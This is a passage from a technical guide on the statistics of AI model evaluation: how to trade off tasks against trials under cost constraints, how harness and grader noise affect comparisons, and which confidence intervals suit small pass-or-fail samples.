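The second term stays the same however the evaluator divides the runs, but the first shrinks as n grows. So if new tasks cost nothing, one trial per task is always the most precise design for conclusions about the wider population.

| Tasks × trials | Standard error of the difference | Minimum detectable difference (t distribution) | Standard error of one model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
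| 12 × 10 | 6.5 points | 20 points | 9.1 points |
| 24 × 5 | 5.8 | 17 | 6.9 |
| 60 × 2 | 5.3 | 15 | 5.1 |
| 120 × 1 | 5.2 | 15 | 4.4 |

(The last column assumes, as before, that one model's expected scores have a between-task variance of 1/12.)

Going from 12 tasks to 120 halves the standard error of one model's score but reduces the standard error of the difference between models by only a fifth. Trial noise contributes 5.0 points to the difference in every row, and only more runs can reduce it. The first few added tasks bring most of the benefit, and 60 tasks with two trials each are almost as precise as 120 with one. The second trial also lets the evaluator estimate the within-cell variance.

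### When tasks cost money to build

Someone has to write each task, check that it can be solved and test its grader. Let c_t be the cost of building one task and c_r the cost of one run. For a single model, n tasks with K trials each cost n(c_t + K c_r). The variance of the score is (B + W/K)/n, where B is the between-task variance and W the mean within-cell variance. Doubling n doubles the cost and halves the variance, so their product doesn't depend on n. The best K is the one that makes this product smallest:

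(B + W/K)(c_t + K c_r) = B c_t + W c_r + B c_r K + W c_t/K

The first two terms don't depend on K. The third rises with K and the fourth falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

**K = √( (W/B) × (c_t/c_r) )**

In a paired comparison, each extra trial takes a run of both models, so the cost is n(c_t + 2K c_r). The variance is (ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K)/n, and the same steps give

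**K = √( (σ_A² + σ_B²) c_t / (2ω² c_r) )**

In the running example, the best number of trials per task is √(7.5 c_t/c_r). This is 10 if building a task uses as much of the budget as about 13 runs, 27 if it uses as much as 100 runs, and 1 if it uses a tenth as much as one run.

The 2 in the formula is the number of runs that each extra trial requires. If the evaluator runs every task under both conditions, the 2 becomes 4, and ten trials are best when building a task uses as much of the budget as about 27 runs. Reusing a suite lowers the best number of trials. If building a task uses as much of the budget as 100 runs but the task serves ten comparisons, each comparison's share is 10 runs. The best number of trials then falls from 27 to about 9.

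Rough cost estimates are enough, because the standard error changes little around the best K. If a task costs as much as 13 runs, using 5 or 20 trials instead of 10 raises the standard error by only about 6% for the same money. Suppose a task costs $100, a run costs $2, and only one condition matters. The planned 12 tasks with ten trials each cost $1,680. The formula gives 19 trials, and about the same money would buy nine tasks with 21 trials each. That reduces the standard error from 6.5 to 6.2 points, but the minimum detectable difference stays at about 20 points because the t distribution has a larger critical value with only nine tasks. With so few tasks, it is better to round K down and build more tasks.

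### Why a paired comparison needs more repeats

Zhou and colleagues derived the single-model formula independently and applied it to their LeetCode results. Within-cell variance was only 0.28 times the between-task variance (using the medians across models), so the best number of runs per problem is K = 0.53√(c_t/c_r). The five runs they used would be the best choice only if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as generating one answer. They estimate that repetition becomes worthwhile when a new problem costs about 3.5 times as much as an answer. But because K has to be a whole number, a second run is better than adding problems only when that ratio is above about 7.

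They also calculated that unlimited runs would divide the variance of a single model's score by 1 + W/B, which had a median of 1.34. This would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the typical model and by 23% for the model that varied most between runs. In the running example, unlimited trials would divide the variance of the paired difference by 16, reducing the standard error by three quarters.

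The two results conflict only in appearance. Pairing cancels the difficulty that both models share but not their trial noise, so repeats matter more. If the two models have the same variances, and ρ is the correlation between their expected scores, then ω² is 2B(1 − ρ). Substituting this into the paired formula gives

K for the paired comparison = K for one model / √(2(1 − ρ))

At a correlation of 0.5, a paired comparison and a single score need the same number of trials per task. At 0.95, the paired comparison needs 3.2 times as many. If two of the typical LeetCode models were that closely correlated, five runs per problem would be best when a problem cost as much as about 9 answers, instead of 88. Wang's measurements, in which pairing removed nearly all the between-task noise, suggest that correlations this high are common between similar models. For two very different models, the correlation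 could be below 0.5. The paired comparison would then need fewer trials per task than a single score, because each new task serves both models.

Zhou and colleagues ran most of their models at a temperature of 0.3, while studies of repeated sampling commonly use 0.6 to 1.0. They warn that the ratio would probably be higher at those temperatures. Their problems also tended to be either easy or impossible for a given model, which limits trial noise.

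### How the variance ratio differs between tests

Agents vary more from run to run. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, published in December 2025, measured this with an unusually large number of trials, 64 per question for most models. It covered GAIA, a test of research and tool use with three levels of difficulty, and 50 random questions from FRAMES, which requires finding and combining facts from several documents. A language model graded the answers. The study reports the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance that lies between questions. The ratio W/B in the cost formula is (1 − ICC)/ICC.

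| Measurement | ICC | Variance ratio in the formula | Best K if a task costs 10 runs | Best K if a task costs 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode, typical model | 0.74–0.78 | 0.28 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5, GAIA level 1 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5, GAIA level 3 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, FRAMES | 0.50 | 1.02 | 3.2 | 10 |
| GPT-4o, GAIA level 3 | 0.30 | 2.29 | 4.8 | 15 |
| Running example, paired | – | 7.5 | 8.7 | 27 |

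(Both models had web search. The first five rows are for one model's score.)

The ratio depends on the model as well as the test. On FRAMES, GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of the eight models (77%) but the lowest ICC. GPT-4o answered 6.6% of the GAIA level 3 questions correctly, and about 70% of its variance was between trials of the same question. An evaluator therefore can't safely reuse the number of trials that worked best for an older model.

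The paper also concludes that more questions are better when only runs cost money. In its example, 400 runs spread over 100 questions give a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs on 10 questions. The example assumes that the between-task variance is five times the within-cell variance. This corresponds to an ICC of 0.83, which is higher than any measured in the study. With an ICC of 0.30, the reduction would still be 61%.

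It also recommends 8 to 16 trials per question for estimating the ICC on structured tasks and at least 32 on complex ones, because its estimates kept falling as trials were added. For GPT-4o on GAIA level 3, the estimate was 0.43 with two trials and 0.30 with 64. Most of this fall comes from the paper's formula, which uses the variance of the question averages as the between-task variance without subtracting the trial noise that remains in those averages. The paper attributes the fall to regression to the mean. Omitting the subtraction would produce estimates of about 0.40, 0.35 and 0.33 with 4, 8 and 16 trials, close to the 0.38, 0.34 and 0.32 that the paper reports.

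With the subtraction, a pilot needs far fewer trials. Zhou and colleagues estimated the ICC from two runs on half their problems and compared it with the value on the other half. The average error was about 0.10. Using all five runs would still have left an error of 0.08, because the two halves contained different problems.

### Running only part of an existing suite

An evaluator with a large existing suite doesn't need to build tasks but may not have enough compute to run them all. In July 2026, Huang examined how many tasks are enough to reach the same conclusion as the full suite. The study replayed completed results from public agent benchmarks, revealing each pair of agents' results task by task in hundreds of different orders. At each stage, a bootstrap test on the results so far either settled whether the first agent's lead exceeded a threshold or left the question open.

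Huang counted a share of the tasks as sufficient if the test gave a wrong answer in at most 5% of cases in each direction, reached a conclusion before covering every group of tasks (such as each code repository) in at most 5% of cases, and left at most 25% of comparisons undecided.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Share needed to detect any lead | Lead above 5 points | Lead above 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
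| AppWorld (using apps through code) | 585 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 278 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | more than 95% | 55% | 35% |

The test usually fell short because it left comparisons undecided, not because it gave wrong answers. With a quarter of SWE-bench Verified, it met the targets for errors and coverage but left 94% of comparisons undecided. So many tasks are needed partly because the strict coverage rule requires almost exactly proportional numbers from each repository. With one task of slack per repository, 75% of SWE-bench Lite was enough to detect any lead.

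Choosing the cheapest tasks first worked badly. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost only 11.5% as much as the full set but never covered the required mix of airline, retail and telecom tasks. An evaluator who had to decide from those tasks alone would have missed four of the five cases where one model led another by more than 5 points.

These shares apply only to the agents and tasks in the records. The replay also treats each recorded pass or fail as final, so it can't measure how often a second run of the full suite would reverse the conclusion. If 15% of AppWorld is enough to rank two agents, the evaluator can use some of the remaining compute for repeats to estimate how often that would happen.

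### Repeating only some of the tasks

Repeats also show how precise the score is. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, September 2026) showed that this takes fewer repeats than one might expect. Suppose a model attempts 880 tasks once each and passes 460. If repeating a task would always give the same result, the model's score on those tasks is exactly 52.3%. If instead it has a 50% chance of passing each task, its expected score is 50% and the extra 20 passes were luck. One run per task can't distinguish these cases, so any interval valid for both has to be wide.

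One method runs every task once, then runs a random subset a second time and counts how often the two results disagree. If they rarely disagree, the unobserved runs probably match the observed ones, so the interval can be narrower. The evaluator must choose the subset before seeing any results. The interval is valid for any pattern of passes and failures, without assuming a normal distribution.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, with 880 tasks and five runs of each. They used 1,100 runs to estimate a model's average over all 4,400. These were one run of every task and a repeat of a quarter of the tasks (220). For 15 of 16 model configurations, the method gave narrower 95% intervals than 1,100 runs drawn at random from the 4,400, and the median reduction in width was 30.6%. The reduction was 3% with 15 repeats and about 33% when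 half or all of the tasks were repeated, so repeating a quarter of the tasks gave most of the gain.

The method depends on repeated runs of the same task mostly agreeing. In the typical configuration, all five runs gave the same result on 89% of the tasks. On recorded agent runs, where each unit was a sequence of up to two attempts, the method gave narrower intervals than random sampling in only 6 of 144 tests. Skipping some tasks to allow more repeats also failed, giving intervals about 30% wider than random sampling.

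The method estimates one model's score on a fixed set of tasks and is less suited to comparing two generations on a wider population of tasks. In the running example, with 120 runs per model, the standard error is 5.4 points for 96 tasks with a second trial on 24 of them, and 5.3 points for 60 tasks with two trials each.

### When more tasks don't help

Adding tasks or trials cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, October 2026) measured this uncertainty using results from 22 agent benchmarks. Nine of them came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which had tested 54 models with 13 harnesses, though most benchmarks used only two or three.

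They define reliability as the share of the variance in measured performance that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. For models on one benchmark, it is

σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_IM²/n + σ_MA²/h + σ_e²/(nh))

where n is the number of tasks and h the number of scaffolds. σ_M² is the variance between models, σ_IM² measures how much models' relative strengths change from task to task, and σ_MA² how much they change from scaffold to scaffold. The last term is everything else, including trial noise, which the study couldn't separate because few cells had repeated runs. With unlimited tasks, the formula becomes σ_M²/(σ_M² + σ_MA²/h), which is below 1 unless every scaffold suits all models equally.

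Reliability on the nine benchmarks was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking complete systems (a particular model in a particular scaffold), but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Unlimited extra tasks would have raised these figures by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark that already had 300 tasks, reliability for ranking models would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153.

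In the running example, suppose the new model's lead varies between harnesses with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the evaluator wants a conclusion about harnesses in general. Testing in only one harness then adds 0.01 to the variance, which raises the standard error from 6.5 to 11.9 points. Using 120 tasks once each would reduce it only to 11.3. Keeping the 12 tasks and running each one five times in each of two harnesses would reduce it to about 9.6, if the harness has the same effect on every task. A company that will use one known harness can ignore this added variance.

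Hardy and colleagues projected that, for ranking models on varied agent work, spreading tasks over nine benchmarks would give a reliability of 0.75, compared with 0.44 for the same total number of tasks in one benchmark. They also estimated that about 14 tasks from each benchmark would reach a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. These projections depend on variances estimated from very few scaffolds, so any single reliability figure is much less certain than the general advantage of using several benchmarks. For example, their measure of how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models was 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58.

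### Giving one model more trials than the other

The two models don't need equal numbers of trials. Suppose the evaluator has 50 stored trials of the old model on each task, all with the current harness and settings, and can afford ten of the new one. The variance of the average difference is

(0.02 + 0.15/50 + 0.15/10)/12 = 0.038/12

The standard error falls from 6.5 to 5.6 points without extra compute. Even unlimited trials of the old model would reduce it only to 5.4, because the new model's noise and the between-task variance remain. The evaluator has to average the old runs task by task. Pooling them into one percentage would lose the pairing and give more weight to tasks with more stored trials.

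When both models need new runs, each model's number of trials should be proportional to its within-cell standard deviation divided by the square root of its cost per run. If the new model costs four times as much to run and is equally noisy, the old one should get twice as many trials. For the price of ten trials of each model, this split would allow about 17 trials of the old model and 8 of the new one, but would reduce the standard error only from 6.5 to 6.3 points.

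Tasks can also have different numbers of trials. For a fixed suite, the best number for each task is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores. If half the tasks had a within-cell variance of 0.25 and the other half 0.05, moving from 10 trials each to 14 and 6 would reduce the standard error of one model's score by about 7%. The evaluator should estimate these variances from an earlier pilot, because adding trials or stopping in response to current results can bias the comparison. A few pilot trials may also make a noisy task look stable, so no task should be cut to a single trial.

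### Grading the same output more than once

The formulas so far treat every grade as exact. When people or language models judge essays, advice or research reports, two graders can disagree about the same output, which adds a third level of noise. Let V be the variance between runs, g the variance between independent gradings of one run, and G the number of gradings. The within-cell variance is then V + g/G. If one grading costs c_g, the same derivation as before gives

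G = √( (g/V) × (c_r/c_g) )

Suppose that graders account for 0.05 of the within-cell variance of 0.15 in the running example. If a run costs as much as ten gradings, it is best to grade each run about twice. If grading by a human expert costs more than the run, it is best to grade each run once. Grading every run three times would reduce the standard error from 6.5 to 6.0 points, and unlimited grading would reduce it only to 5.8.

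Studies of human graders reach different conclusions, partly because they measure different things. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, for the same number of ratings, rankings of machine translation systems were consistently more stable when each document had one rating than when half as many documents had two. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) simulated ratings based on real data about toxic and offensive posts. It found that even 5 to 10 ratings per item were too few for many common measures, and that in some cases the best use of a fixed budget was as many as 100 ratings per item.

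The studies probably conflict because they turn ratings into scores differently. In the translation study, a system's score is an average, so a harsh rating on one document and a generous one on another tend to cancel. Homan and colleagues often measured the absolute distance between a model's rating and the average human rating. Errors in the human average can't cancel this way, because an absolute distance is never negative. With few ratings per item, even a perfect model appears to make errors, and adding items doesn't remove them. An evaluator who averages quality scores should therefore prioritize adding tasks, while one who measures how closely a model matches human opinion needs many ratings of each item.

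Raters also have habits that carry over from one item to the next. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compared simulations that track each rater across items with simulations that draw new raters for every item. Tracking raters increased the number of ratings needed for a significant result, and on a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, it raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100. Simulations that ignore these habits can therefore overstate a planned study's statistical power.

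The same problem affects model judges. If a judge scores long answers higher and the new model writes longer ones, running that judge ten times will repeat the bias. Using several judges can reduce it, but each needs enough data. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) varied the number of judges while keeping the total number of comparisons fixed. Adding judges made the final ranking more accurate when there were many comparisons but less accurate when there were few, because each judge then made too few comparisons to give a clear ranking. Using the same judges for both models also matters, because a judge that is equally strict with both has little effect on the difference between their scores.

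## Confidence intervals for small cells and small suites

The formulas for choosing the number of tasks and trials treat an average score as normally distributed. The *central limit theorem* justifies this when the average covers many independent results. But a cell in the running example has only ten pass-or-fail trials, and a suite of 12 tasks is also small. With so few results, the usual 95% interval (the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) can be badly wrong.

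### Why the usual interval fails at small counts

Suppose a model passes a task in 9 of 10 trials. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/10), or 9.5 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval runs from 71% to an impossible 109%. If the model passes all ten trials, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width, even though a model with a true success rate of 90% would pass all ten 35% of the time.

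The *coverage* of an interval is how often it contains the true value over many repetitions. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. If the true success rate is 90%, the usual interval from ten trials contains it only 65% of the time, and almost all the misses come from perfect scores.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured this problem by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). Even with 100 items, the usual 95% interval covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. For 10 items, an exact calculation of the same average coverage gives about 77%. The impossible and zero-width intervals also appeared in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-problem mathematics competition.

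The bootstrap also gives an interval with no width after a perfect score, because resampling from ten passes can only give ten passes. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated tests of 15 to 100 items and found that bootstrap intervals were almost always too narrow. On paired pass-or-fail data, no version of the bootstrap reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items.

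### Three better intervals for a single cell

Let k be the number of passes in n trials, and let z be 1.96.

The **Wilson interval** changes how the standard error is calculated. The usual interval calculates it from the observed rate, which is why it vanishes at 10 of 10. Wilson's method calculates it from each possible true rate p, and keeps every p that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate. The limits are the solutions of (k/n − p)² = z²p(1 − p)/n, a quadratic equation that gives

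(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)

Because z² is about 3.84, the centre of the interval is roughly the success rate after adding two passes and two failures.

The **Clopper-Pearson interval** uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the success rate at which k or more passes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, gives the limits in terms of the Beta distribution. If B(q; a, b) is the value below which a share q of a Beta(a, b) distribution lies, the interval runs from

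B(0.025; k, n − k + 1) to B(0.975; k + 1, n − k)

with a lower limit of 0 when k = 0 and an upper limit of 1 when k = n.

The **Beta-posterior interval** is Bayesian. It starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about the success rate before seeing any results. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the distribution after the results (the *posterior*) is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), and the middle 95% of it runs from

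B(0.025; k + 1, n − k + 1) to B(0.975; k + 1, n − k + 1)

Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in this range. Many people wrongly read an ordinary confidence interval the same way.

| Result | Usual | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 41.6–98.4% | 39.7–89.2% | 34.8–93.3% | 39.0–89.1% |
| 10 of 10 | 100–100% | 72.2–100% | 69.2–100% | 71.5–99.8% |
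| 0 of 50 | 0–0% | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% | 0.05–7.0% |

For 7 successes in 10 trials, the Wilson and Beta intervals are about 50 percentage points wide, the usual interval is 57 and the Clopper-Pearson interval is 59. The usual interval is wider than Wilson's here and still has worse coverage. Thulin shows that Clopper-Pearson intervals are on average wider than Wilson's by about 1/n, which is 10 points with 10 trials and 1 point with 100.

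Their coverage with ten trials depends on the true success rate:

| True success rate | Usual | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 90% | 65% | 93% | 99% | 93% |
| 99% | 10% | 90% | 99.6% | 90% |

Only Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage for every true rate. Wilson and Beta intervals are designed for about 95% coverage on average, so they fall a little short at some rates. The Beta interval also always excludes rates of exactly 0% and 100%. After 10 successes in 10 trials, its upper limit is 99.8%, so it misses the true rate of a model that never fails the task.

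Wilson's interval is a good default. Bowyer and colleagues recommend it or the Beta interval for a single score, and Arawjo recommends it for pass-or-fail tests of 15 to 100 items. Clopper-Pearson is better when overconfidence would be harmful, for example in a claim that a model rarely does something dangerous. Thulin notes that some regulators require exact intervals, such as Clopper-Pearson, for this reason.

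Thulin also gives a formula for the number of trials needed to get a Clopper-Pearson interval of a chosen width. For a success rate near 80%, an interval 20 percentage points wide takes about 72 trials, and one 10 points wide takes about 266. The Wilson interval takes roughly 10 fewer trials at the 20-point width and 20 fewer at the 10-point width. Ten trials per cell are therefore far too few to measure the success rate on one task precisely.

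All three methods assume that the trials are independent and share one success rate. That suits repeated trials of one cell, but the interval then describes only that cell. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of when language models intervene to protect someone, ran each model 30 times in each setting. Where a behaviour appeared in all 30 runs, the Wilson interval was 88.6% to 100%. The paper notes that these intervals don't support conclusions about other scenarios, because it used only one.

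### The rule of three

Safety tests often end with no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.00

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so **p is about 3/n**. With 0 failures in 50 trials, the bound is 6% (5.8% without the approximation). With 0 failures in 10 trials, it is 30% (26% without the approximation). Showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials with no failures.

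The table above shows upper limits of about 7% for 0 of 50, higher than the rule of three gives, because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% for each side. Replacing 0.05 with 0.025 changes the 3 in the rule to 3.7. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice that loses sight of the user's goal, gives a two-sided Wilson limit of 5.6% for 0 cases in 65 responses, while the rule of three gives 4.6%. Either limit is acceptable if the evaluator says which one it is.

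Suppose the new model in the running example never deletes a user's files in the 120 runs of one condition. The rule puts its average deletion rate on those 12 tasks below 2.5%. This holds even if some tasks are riskier than others, because for a given average rate, unequal risks make zero deletions less likely.

The bound is much weaker for the wider population of tasks. If 22% of that population were tasks that trigger a deletion every time, a random suite of 12 would contain none of them 5% of the time. More trials on the same 12 tasks could not rule out that the suite had missed such tasks.

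### Comparing two cells

Suppose the old model passes a task in 3 of 10 trials and the new model passes it in 7 of 10. The trials are independent, so this is an unpaired comparison of two success rates. The usual interval for the 40-point difference runs from −0.2 to +80 points.

*Newcombe's interval* combines the two Wilson intervals. Let p₁ be the new model's observed rate, with Wilson limits l₁ and u₁, and let p₂, l₂ and u₂ be the same for the old model. The limits for the difference are

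lower = (p₁ − p₂) − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

upper = (p₁ − p₂) + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²)

The lower limit for the gap uses the distance from the new model's rate down to its lower limit and the distance from the old model's rate up to its upper limit, since both changes would make the gap smaller. The Wilson intervals are 39.7–89.2% for the new model and 10.8–60.3% for the old one, so both distances are 30.3 points. Combining them gives 42.9, and the lower limit is 40 − 42.9, or about −3 points. The distances for the upper limit are both 19.2 points, which gives an upper limit of about +67 points.

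The Bayesian method draws many pairs of success rates, one from Beta(8, 4) for the new model and one from Beta(4, 8) for the old, and subtracts the old rate from the new. The middle 95% of the differences runs from about −5 to +67 points, close to Newcombe's interval. The new model has the higher rate in 96% of draws. The interval still includes zero because a two-sided 95% interval excludes zero only when more than 97.5% of draws fall on one side of it.

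Fisher's exact test is more conservative, with p = 0.18. Bowyer and colleagues explain that it corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with extreme priors, one favouring perfect performance by one model and one favouring complete failure by the other. They found the test too conservative in small samples and recommend the Bayesian interval instead. Newcombe's interval is equally reasonable here and needs no random draws. With 20 trials per model and the same success rates, it would be +9 to +62 points, which excludes zero.

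### Comparing two models on ten tasks

The same totals mean something different if each model attempts ten tasks once. The scores are then paired, and the interval depends on which tasks each model passes. Let a be the number that only the new model passes and b the number that only the old one passes. The *Bonett-Price interval* adds one to each count and two to the number of tasks. With x = (a + 1)/(n + 2) and y = (b + 1)/(n + 2), it is

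(x − y) ± 1.96 × √((x + y − (x − y)²)/(n + 2))

| Only new passes | Only old passes | Bonett-Price interval | McNemar's exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −2 to +69 points | 0.125 |
| 5 | 1 | −9 to +76 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 3 | −20 to +87 | 0.34 |

The old model passes 3 tasks and the new one 7 in every row, but the interval widens as the models disagree more.

The first row also shows that the simpler methods can mislead. The usual paired interval is +8 to +72 points, the bootstrap interval is +10 to +70, and the interval based on the t distribution is +3 to +77. All three exclude zero, which makes the new model's lead look significant, but four disagreements can never give an exact p-value below 0.125. The bootstrap could not produce a negative difference here because the observed results contain no task that only the old model passes.

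Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian method for paired results. It draws 10,000 combinations of the two models' success rates and the correlation between their results, from a prior that favours positive correlations. It weights each combination by how well it predicts the observed numbers of tasks that both models pass, only one passes or neither passes. The interval is the middle 95% of the weighted differences between the two success rates. In their simulations with small samples, every non-Bayesian method they tried had much worse coverage, but they did not try Bonett-Price.

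In Arawjo's direct comparison, Bonett-Price had better worst-case coverage, controlled false positives better and was much faster. The Bayesian method also got worse beyond about 125 items, probably because fewer of the 10,000 combinations fit the results as data accumulate, so the interval is based on only a few draws. Bonett-Price therefore seems the better default for paired pass-or-fail scores. Arawjo's free Python package, *evalstats*, selects it automatically but gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would not analyse this example.

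### Few tasks with many trials

None of these pass-or-fail intervals suits 12 tasks with ten trials per cell, because repeated trials are not extra tasks. The simplest solution is to calculate a *t interval* from the 12 differences between the models' task averages:

average difference ± t × s/√12

Here s is the standard deviation of the 12 differences, and t is 2.20 for a 95% interval. The number of tasks determines t, however many trials each task has. The standard error in the running example is 6.5 points, so a 12-point lead has an interval of −2 to +26 points.

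The t interval is exact if the differences follow a normal distribution. With one pass-or-fail trial per cell, each difference can only be −1, 0 or 1, so normality is a poor assumption. Averaging ten trials per cell makes it more reasonable because each difference can then take many values.

Another option is to resample whole tasks. The evaluator draws 12 tasks at random with replacement, keeps all the trials of each, recalculates the difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests how models reason in games, trials within a condition shared a prompt, a history and a game. Resampling whole cells gave intervals a median of 4.1 times wider than Wilson's for individual models, and 7.6 times wider for all the models pooled.

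Resampling tasks handles the grouping correctly, but it gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few tasks. With n tasks, the spread of the resampled averages is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), and the method does not account for the uncertainty in estimating that spread from few tasks. The coverage figures in the table below assume normally distributed differences, and those for resampling are approximate. The last column gives the typical margin of the t interval in the running example with ten trials per cell.

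| Tasks | t | Coverage of ±1.96 standard errors | Coverage when resampling tasks | Margin of the t interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 81% | 75% | ±56 points |
| 5 | 2.78 | 88% | 85% | ±28 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 92% | 90% | ±16 |
| 12 | 2.20 | 92% | 91% | ±14 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 94% | 93% | ±10 |

Ten tasks is a rough cutoff. With fewer, intervals from resampling miss the true difference at least twice as often as they should, and the t interval quickly becomes too wide to be useful.

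The t interval also depends more on the assumption of a normal distribution when there are few tasks. Suppose the new model gains 60 points on one task in ten and nothing on the rest, for an average gain of 6 points. A random suite of five tasks has a 59% chance of including none of the tasks that improved, and a suite of 12 has a 28% chance. With many trials per cell, both methods would then give a narrow interval around zero and miss the true gain, because the observed scores contain no evidence of it.

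Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions in related groups, which is mathematically the same as simulating trials grouped by task. They drew an overall success rate θ and a number d that controls how similar the groups are, then drew each group's success rate from a Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)) distribution. The correlation between results in the same group is 1/(1 + d), which averages about 0.6 in their simulations.

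Intervals that ignored the groups had poor coverage. Clustered standard errors with the usual 1.96 multiplier also gave too little coverage in small samples, because they estimate the spread from only a few groups. Only a Bayesian model with the same group structure had the right coverage at every size tested. This is a simple hierarchical model, a type covered in a later section. The researchers knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for such data. A t interval on the group averages is an obvious alternative when groups are the same size, as in the running example, but the comparison did not include one.

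### When the normal approximation is good enough

Miller recommends the normal approximation when scores have finite variance and the number of questions is large. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling or the estimate is complicated, and advises using at least 1,000 questions, which would make most new tests large enough for the approximation. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands of questions, but object that specialised tests are often much smaller because good tasks are expensive. MLE-bench, for example, has 75 machine-learning competitions. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately give no exact number at which the approximation becomes safe.

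With a few hundred results and a score well away from 0% or 100%, the choice between the usual interval and Wilson's hardly matters. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model correctly identifies 88% of 300 cases. The usual interval is 84.3–91.7%, and Wilson's is 83.8–91.2%. For Llama 3 405B's score of 89.0% on the 164 problems in HumanEval, the usual interval is 84.2–93.8%, and Wilson's is 83.3–92.9%.

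The usual confidence interval can fail even on a large test if there are very few passes or very few failures. With 1,000 questions and a true success rate of 99.9%, there is a 37% chance of no failures, and the interval then has no width. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports Wilson intervals because its groups of tasks are small and many of its rates are close to zero. Wilson's interval works for large and small samples, so an evaluator with a single pass-or-fail score has little reason to use anything simpler.

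Wilson's formula covers only independent pass-or-fail results, while Miller's normal approximation also works for partial credit, averages over several trials, paired differences and groups of related questions. It is the simplest choice for these when there are hundreds of independent tasks or groups. With 12 tasks, replacing the multiplier 1.96 with 2.20 keeps most of this flexibility.

### How much the Bayesian intervals depend on the prior

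The main simulations favored the Bayesian intervals because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true success rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method used as its prior. When the two match, 95% Bayesian intervals must have 95% coverage on average, so good coverage in these simulations is little evidence of how the intervals would perform on real models.

The paper's appendix gives stronger evidence by keeping the uniform prior but generating data from success rates concentrated around 50%, 83% or 17%. The Bayesian intervals for a single model were then too wide in small samples, which is a safer error than being too narrow, but this improved with more data. Their coverage was generally at least as good as the normal approximation's. In the paired setting, the Bayesian and usual paired intervals had very similar coverage when both models were fixed at the same success rate,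 but the Bayesian method was more reliable when the rates differed.

The choice of prior still matters for a single cell with an extreme result. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is another common choice for evaluators who don't want to assume much, but it gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. After 10 successes in 10 trials, the lower limit is 78% with the Jeffreys prior and 72% with the uniform prior. An evaluator who needs to show a success rate above 75% could pass or fail depending on the prior, and should choose the prior before seeing the results.

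In a small suite, the prior for how much tasks differ also matters, because 12 tasks provide little information about that spread. Bowyer and colleagues' checks on grouped data changed the overall success rate but kept the same assumption about differences between groups, so they don't show how well the method works when that assumption is wrong. An evaluator can check whether the conclusion depends on the prior by repeating the analysis with priors that assume smaller and larger differences between tasks. If it does, the suite needs more tasks.

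## When a few trials are enough and when they are not

How many runs an evaluator needs depends on the claim. One run can show that a model is able to do something, but showing that two models are equally good can take a thousand runs of each. Ten trials can give a confidence interval that covers half the scale, but they are still enough to support a conclusion that holds for every value in that interval.

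### Showing that a model can do something

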